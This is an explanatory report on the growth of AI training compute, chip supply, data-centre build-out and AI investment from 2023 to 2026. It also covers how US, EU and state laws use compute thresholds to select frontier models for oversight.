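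Most downloads are of models with fewer than one billion parameters, so a count of larger models is a poor guide to typical use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the average size of a model downloaded from Hugging Face rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025. A small number of very large models pulled up the average, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. According to The AI Wire, models under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history. Language models are larger than many other kinds, such as the small models that search engines use to compare texts. Among the language models that *The ATOM Report* tracks, about 75% of downloads are of models under 10 billion parameters, and the most popular group has 7 to 9 billion.

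A count of models by size cannot, by itself, show how many capable models exist. A list that starts at one billion parameters gives one entry each to a model that runs on a laptop and a model with trillions of parameters. Size is also a poor guide to ability across model families. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a test of 18 tasks in which a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters scored higher than a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active.

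A threshold that rises with the largest training run avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI also counted the notable models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time. The median since 2010 is three a year, with a weak long-run upward trend of about 11% a year, although growth was faster between 2019 and 2024. By this measure, most of the growth in the other counts has come from models trained with much less compute than the largest run. This method depends on knowing how much compute the largest run used, which the companies with the largest runs seldom publish.

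## 2023 to 2026: chips, data centres and capital

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies rushed to buy chips to train language models and run them for users. The leading developers now publish little about their training runs, so outsiders track the growth through evidence that is harder to hide, such as chip sales, company accounts and satellite photographs of building sites. Epoch AI compiles most of the public estimates. For most chips, its uncertainty range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

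### The H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia's H100 replaced the A100 in late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of that year and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. An A100 cost around $12,000 and an H100 around $25,000, but the H100 performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second, so the same computing power cost about a third less. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to company accounts cited by Epoch AI.

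Supply could grow this quickly partly because the factories already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary on the state of AI in 2026, notes that manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, began shipping in late 2024. One Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. By January 2026, one Blackwell model, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the H100 brought in less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The computing power that a dollar could buy barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled because buyers moved to Blackwell.

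Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The method, described in its *AI Chip Sales*, is to divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. This measures what a chip can do on paper, but real performance also depends on things like memory. The difference can be large. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year, while its capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

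By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need three to six months to install new chips. Nvidia made over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest for their own data centres. Google's chips, TPUs, have become a large part of the growth. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all chip makers' sales to the end of 2025.

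### The largest data centres

In August 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX and known as SpaceXAI, launched the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By early September it had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has tracked the record since then, and the last row of the table comes from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026.

| Date | Largest data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents |
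|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 |
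| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
| By November 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1.5 million |

The record for an AI supercomputer's computing power has doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3× a year. Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the leading machines doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 equal about 7,900 H100s, so Colossus 2 has about 190 times their computing power. At the same utilisation, it could do GPT-4's 95 days of training in half a day. In practice it would take longer, because chips lose more time to communication as a run spreads across more of them.

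Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the growth of xAI's data centre of that name, where contractors began clearing land in February 2025. By October the first 110,000 Blackwell chips were running, and by June 2026 there were about 440,000, drawing 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the site had cost $35.8 billion by then. These figures come from SpaceX's filings and from satellite images, in which Epoch AI counts cooling units to work out how much heat the chips can give off. To get electricity quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi. Data centres drawing about a gigawatt usually take around two years to build.

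The estimates do not always agree. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, also from November, still lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. At the June ratio of power to computing, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 1,300 megawatts, so one of the figures is probably out of date. The ranking puts New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts, because Amazon's Trainium chips do less computing per watt.

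The size of a site does not show the size of a training run either. Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor also use Colossus 2, and companies can divide a site between training, experiments and serving users.

### The growth rates

Epoch AI's current rates cover different periods, which people often leave out when they quote them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
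| Cost of training them | 3.5× | Not stated |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | Since 2023 |

Newly sold computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when sales of the H100 chip rose sharply. Growth then slowed to the current rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

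The cost and performance figures fit the compute figure well. If each year developers spend 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. The cost growth is much faster than the 2.4× a year that Cottier and colleagues found in 2024. Over five years, costs would grow 80-fold at 2.4× a year and 525-fold at 3.5×.

The 5× annual growth rate has a 90% range of 4× to 6×, and there is less evidence for it in recent years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute five years earlier, an average growth of 4.2× a year. If the 5× trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either some developer has trained a model at that scale without disclosing it, or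 growth has slowed.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute since 2018 into increases in the number of chips (1.69× a year), the length of training runs (1.53×) and the speed of each chip (1.41×). These unrounded factors multiply to 3.65× a year, which is less than the 4.17× measured directly.

Gaps in the records account for most of the difference. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three records, the product grew 4.27× a year, slightly more than the direct estimate. Better utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with utilisation figures, which would raise the 3.65× estimate to 4.0×, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

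On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Most of the growth therefore came from using more chips and running them for longer, and both have limits.

The 5× rate is for language models since 2020, so these factors do not apply to it exactly. Epoch AI found that run length for frontier language models grew 1.4× a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.4, and then by 1.41 for faster chips, implies that the number of chips grew about 2.5× a year.

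### How long a training run can last

A training run could in principle last for years, but a developer that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and training methods available at the start. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a given budget buys grows about 1.35× a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these gains make the same budget about four times as effective each year.

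Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early gives the run more time, but with older chips and methods. If the run lasts L years, its useful compute by that date is proportional to:

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. The estimate ranges from 6 to 14 months, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve.

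By the same formula, a run of one year would achieve 94% of the maximum, and a run of 18 months about 70%. A developer could therefore go somewhat past the nine-month limit with little loss, especially since engineers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

On the current trend, training runs will reach this length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. To maintain 5× growth, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 3.5-fold each year instead of 2.5-fold.

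### The largest run and the world's supply of chips

If the computing power used by the largest training run grows 5× a year while newly sold computing power grows 2.5×, the run's share of new computing power doubles every year. That cannot last, but how soon it becomes a problem depends on the starting share, which is still small.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 3.2 times an A100's. At one-third utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 48,000 H100s for a year. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. Grok 4's training therefore needed about 0.4% of the computing those new chips could do in a year. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would reach a tenth by about 2030 and 100% by about 2033. If an undisclosed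 run in 2025 was ten times larger, those dates would be about three years earlier.

The companies will run into the limit sooner, because they also need chips for experiments and for their users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If these rates continue and Anthropic grows as fast as OpenAI, a combined share of 20% will double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% in five.

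After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, the world would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 every year to keep supply growing 4× a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $19 trillion in 2030. The world economy produces little more than $100 trillion a year today. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

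Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Companies could still train new models with the chips they had, and the stock would keep growing, but more slowly.

### Where the money came from

In January 2023 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced a further investment over several years, which Bloomberg put at $10 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Emirati fund, announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States.

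Construction lags well behind announcements of this kind. In November 2026 Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts in operation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. At that rate, the working part of Abilene would have cost about $31 billion, or some 6% of the announced total. Epoch AI's records for early 2026 list Stargate sites in New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin that had no working chips.

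Most of the money for data centres has come from a few large cloud companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their yearly spending on buildings and equipment as $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Spending was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022, although Nvidia's data-centre sales tripled over about the same period. The cloud companies had probably moved money from other equipment to AI chips, so their total spending did not show the first year of the AI boom.

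Wall Street analysts' forecasts for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reports. Vanguard's forecast is $777 billion, and FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Those five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). To reach $730 billion, they would have to average $191 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

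Spending by these companies has grown about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar has grown 1.49× a year. Together, these give yearly growth of 2.5×, the same as the growth in newly sold computing power.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, the offering would pay for two years of computing, or less than one year if spending kept quadrupling annually. Anthropic also had revenue running at close to $45 billion a year by May, so it does not depend on the offering alone.

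### How much of the money pays for training

Only a small part of the computing bought with these sums goes into training finished models, though people often treat the sums as a measure of how fast models are growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
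|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. Google rents about half of its AI computing to cloud customers or uses it for cloud products, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its apps.

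The developers also use much of their computing for work other than training finished models. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, when research had a larger share, most of the research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If all five developers had divided their computing in these proportions, less than a tenth of the world's AI chips would have been training finished models.

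Investment can therefore rise because the number of users grows, even if models do not get larger. It can also rise while the compute used for final training falls, as when OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

The total computing power a single developer uses is a better guide. OpenAI's grew about 4× a year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, which is close to the growth rate of training compute. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the two are still growing at similar rates.

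Investment is more useful for estimating how large a training run could be. Most of the chips companies are buying can either train models or run them, so a company that bought them to serve users could move a large share to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates that, if past trends hold, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site in Louisiana by January 2028, so a shortage of large sites is unlikely to prevent such a run.

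### Whether the spending will last

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI finds that this cash has grown about 23% a year while their capital spending has grown 70%, and in June 2026 it projected that spending would overtake cash in the third quarter. The date varies with the company and the method. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028 on its current trend. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion the year before.

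All five companies were still profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over several years. But they need outside money to keep increasing their spending at this rate. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans and concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading developers getting more computing power.

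Lenders and shareholders will presumably keep providing money only if customers pay for what the data centres produce. Demand has been strong so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion twelve months earlier, and Anthropic's was growing faster. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests there was no surplus of chips. Epoch AI's rough estimate was that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them three- to fourfold.

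Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, doubts that this demand will make the developers rich. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he argues that the shortage of early 2026 came from the sudden success of one use, software development. He expects model developers to end up as low-margin suppliers of a commodity. The two positions are compatible, because demand for tokens can keep growing while competition pushes the price down. The price of a given level of capability has been falling fast. If both positions are right, investors could lose money on data centres that are fully in use.

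A fall in spending would also affect the wider economy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

Growth in computing power would slow but not stop if spending levelled off. Chips would still improve, so the same budget would buy about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, compared with 2.5 times if spending kept growing at its current rate. Existing data centres would keep running, and a developer could still set a record by giving one training run a larger share of them.

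## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds in law

Until 2023, training compute was mainly a measure researchers used to plot the history of AI. In October of that year, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union set a lower limit of 10^25 FLOP in its AI Act in 2024, and American states have since passed their own laws. These limits are called compute thresholds, and developers whose models exceed them take on legal duties.

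### The American order and its successor

The order was about "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023), which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding software flaws to attack, or evading human control. Officials would struggle to apply that definition to a model that had not yet been trained. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical criteria, and until then it used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

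Companies above the limit had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order did not stop them from training or releasing any model.

Executive Order 14110 also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. About 101,000 H100 chips reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, almost exactly the number in xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024. At one-third utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in 35 days.

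No known model was above the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that compute, and at a growth rate of 5× a year the largest models would have reached the threshold in about a year. In early 2024 Rahman and colleagues expected the top models to pass 10^26 that year. The first model known to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. President Donald Trump had revoked the order on 20 January, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). xAI probably did most of Grok 3's training while the reporting duty still applied.

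Trump signed a loose replacement, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order sets no compute threshold. Agencies are to select models using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies may volunteer to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Testing a dangerous ability directly is a better measure of risk than compute, but officials can only test a model once it exists, and a developer cannot tell from its training plans whether a secret test will cover its model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

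### Two thresholds in the European Union

The AI Act's higher threshold, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its parameter count, training data and number of users.

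The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a lower threshold to help settle which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider has lighter duties, mainly to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields, which notes that the criterion is only indicative. A speech-transcription model above the threshold is still too narrow to qualify, and a model below it can qualify if it is general enough.

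PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that 10^23 FLOP is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The legal threshold would then match the cut-off in BMList and similar lists, but only with very long training. At six operations per parameter per token, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla study's rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would need only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have about 29 billion parameters. Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model of 2019, at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, would fall below even the draft figure.

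The guidelines also count people who adapt someone else's model as providers, but only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Very few adaptations come close to that threshold.

The Commission gained full powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It can now demand information, test models itself and require providers to reduce risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the 10^25 threshold in Article 51.

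In the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, lawmakers call the figure an "initial threshold" that should change with technology. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

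### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue figures. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

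The revenue test protects small companies as computing gets cheaper and more of them can afford 10^26 operations. It also exempts a new company that has raised billions of dollars but sells little, even if its model is among the largest.

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
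| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing and risk reduction | In force |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | 10^23, indicative | Documentation and copyright duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports, and a published framework above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, with $500 million in revenue | Published framework and incident reports | From January 2027 |

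### The case for a compute threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute works better than any other measure as a first filter. Its main advantage is that developers plan large training runs in detail, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts and can protect the weights from the first day. Another is that cutting compute weakens the model if the developer's methods stay the same. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

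The threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but none of these relationships is exact. How much harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want the threshold used only to select models for closer examination, with tests of the model itself determining what precautions it needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly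 users in the EU must assess their own risks.

How precise a compute threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a duty to register a system. If the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but the government still learns much more about the field. Rules that restrict how companies can release a model would need more careful criteria. By that standard, compute suited Biden's order well. It suits the AI Act less well, because the Act also requires providers to reduce risks, although they can contest the presumption. This argument only answers the objection that a threshold catches models unnecessarily. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold still gets no scrutiny.

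### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of another number. Researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody can tell whether a figure is right. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, occur in models far below either threshold.

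Her main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with 22 times as many parameters. But the thresholds are based on compute, and Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Rahman and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B, and counting operations gives about 7 × 10^23 for the Llama model. The comparison is still evidence against compute thresholds, but it is much stronger evidence against parameter counts. Both models are also below 10^25 FLOP, so neither law would have treated them differently.

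Hooker also objects that the rules do not specify which operations count, which leaves loopholes. Heim and Koessler reply that the details hardly matter when compute grows fourfold a year. This is true of the long-run trend, but the details do matter to a company whose model is close to the threshold. If one way of counting gives 0.8 × 10^25 operations and another gives 1.2 × 10^25, the law presumes systemic risk only under the second.

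Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, together with an index combining several measures of performance. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. It would also make the threshold harder to know in advance, and it would capture the year's largest models whether or not any of them was dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue against using the index as a first filter because capability can't be measured early enough.

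### Capability that training compute misses

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute toward thresholds. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet post-training and similar enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggested building a margin of about tenfold into the threshold to allow for future improvements. The EU and California decided to count post-training compute as well. That choice has proved better suited to the reasoning models that appeared later in 2024, which rely more heavily on post-training.

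Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it can give a developer comparable abilities for much less compute, which may keep the new model below the threshold. The EU's guidelines therefore also count the compute used to train the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge. This rule is easy to apply when a company distils its own model, but much harder when a developer has secretly trained on the outputs of a competitor's model, since regulators would first have to find out.

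Compute spent after training is the hardest case for thresholds. A model can do better without any change to its parameters by producing many answers and picking the best, or by reasoning for much longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this "threatens to break" the whole approach, since a model below a threshold could perform like one above it. In a hypothetical example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly needs only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute per answer.

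This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Using a lot of compute per answer is also expensive, which restricts how many people can use a model this way, though one well-funded attacker might need only a few answers.

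A law could count compute at the time of use, but then the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. It could also add a lower training threshold alongside 10^26, but this would make sense only if the lower one applied to models that run with a lot of compute. Ansari looks at rules for the companies that run models. He rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the models' use, and finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Ansari would still keep training thresholds as a first screen, as would Heim and Koessler.

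### How many models are above the thresholds

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that may have. It labels the estimate "high-precision" for only nine of the 33. Eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 3, have no estimate and are listed because of their performance and their developers' resources. Two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, though the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 also has an estimate above 10^26.

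In a May 2025 study, Epoch AI also projected how these numbers would grow. The study first calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from the developer's hardware spending, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of the run. For example, $10 billion would buy about 286,000 H100s at $35,000 each, including servers and networking. Running for 100 days at one-third utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations.

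The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and how compute has been spread across models since 2010. Epoch AI adjusts the historical spread to match the expected number of models near the largest run, draws each year's models from it at random, and counts those above the threshold.

The three scenarios differ in spending, the total number of models and the number near the top.

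| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6× a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending. Its $30 billion figure now looks too low, since SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had cost more than that by June 2026, although that cost includes more than hardware and the site does more than train one model. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion for the median scenario and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but cut both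 because the training runs would have needed too much electricity.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately forecasts 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year earlier.

The median projection also implied ten models above 10^26 by 2026, while three have published estimates above that level. This is weak evidence that the projection was too high, because late reporting and secrecy keep the public count too low. The laws let governments obtain figures that outsiders can't, but the public count has become less reliable just as the law has come to depend on it.

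### The drift of a fixed number

At 5× a year, the compute of the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months (12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 5). GPT-4 used about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, and Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold two years later. If the trend has continued, the largest run now uses about 500 times the threshold. Lawmakers chose the threshold to single out the most advanced models, but it will soon cover many ordinary ones.

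Cheaper chips add to the effect. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.49× a year, so a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3 million in 2026. The threshold therefore gives small developers less protection every year.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a model could have the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 and still be well below the threshold. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, something that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. The pace is uncertain, and Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8× to 5.3× a year, or about 6-fold to 150-fold over three years.

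Whether a government should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. To keep covering only the most advanced models, the government would have to raise it tenfold about every 17 months. To keep covering every model with a particular dangerous ability, the government would have to cut it to a tenth about every 25 months, assuming algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and say the right direction is not obvious. They read the AI Act as aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, which favours raising the threshold.

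A higher threshold would leave regulators with fewer models to examine, but it would exempt some models from scrutiny while people were still learning to misuse them. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 keeps those models under scrutiny and gives companies a stable rule, but it increases the regulators' workload. If the forecast is right, the Commission would have to find staff to oversee the providers of 165 models by the end of 2028.

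## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models, cheaper capability and trillion-parameter open models

A compute threshold works as a filter only while models trained with more compute are also more capable. That relationship weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Over the next year the leading models' scores rose faster than before, although most used little more training compute than GPT-4. In 2026 pre-training began to improve again, and the largest open-weight models exceeded two trillion parameters.

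### What reasoning models changed

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model with a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. With enough training, the model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps, notice mistakes and try again before it answers. Each answer takes more computing because the model produces many more tokens.

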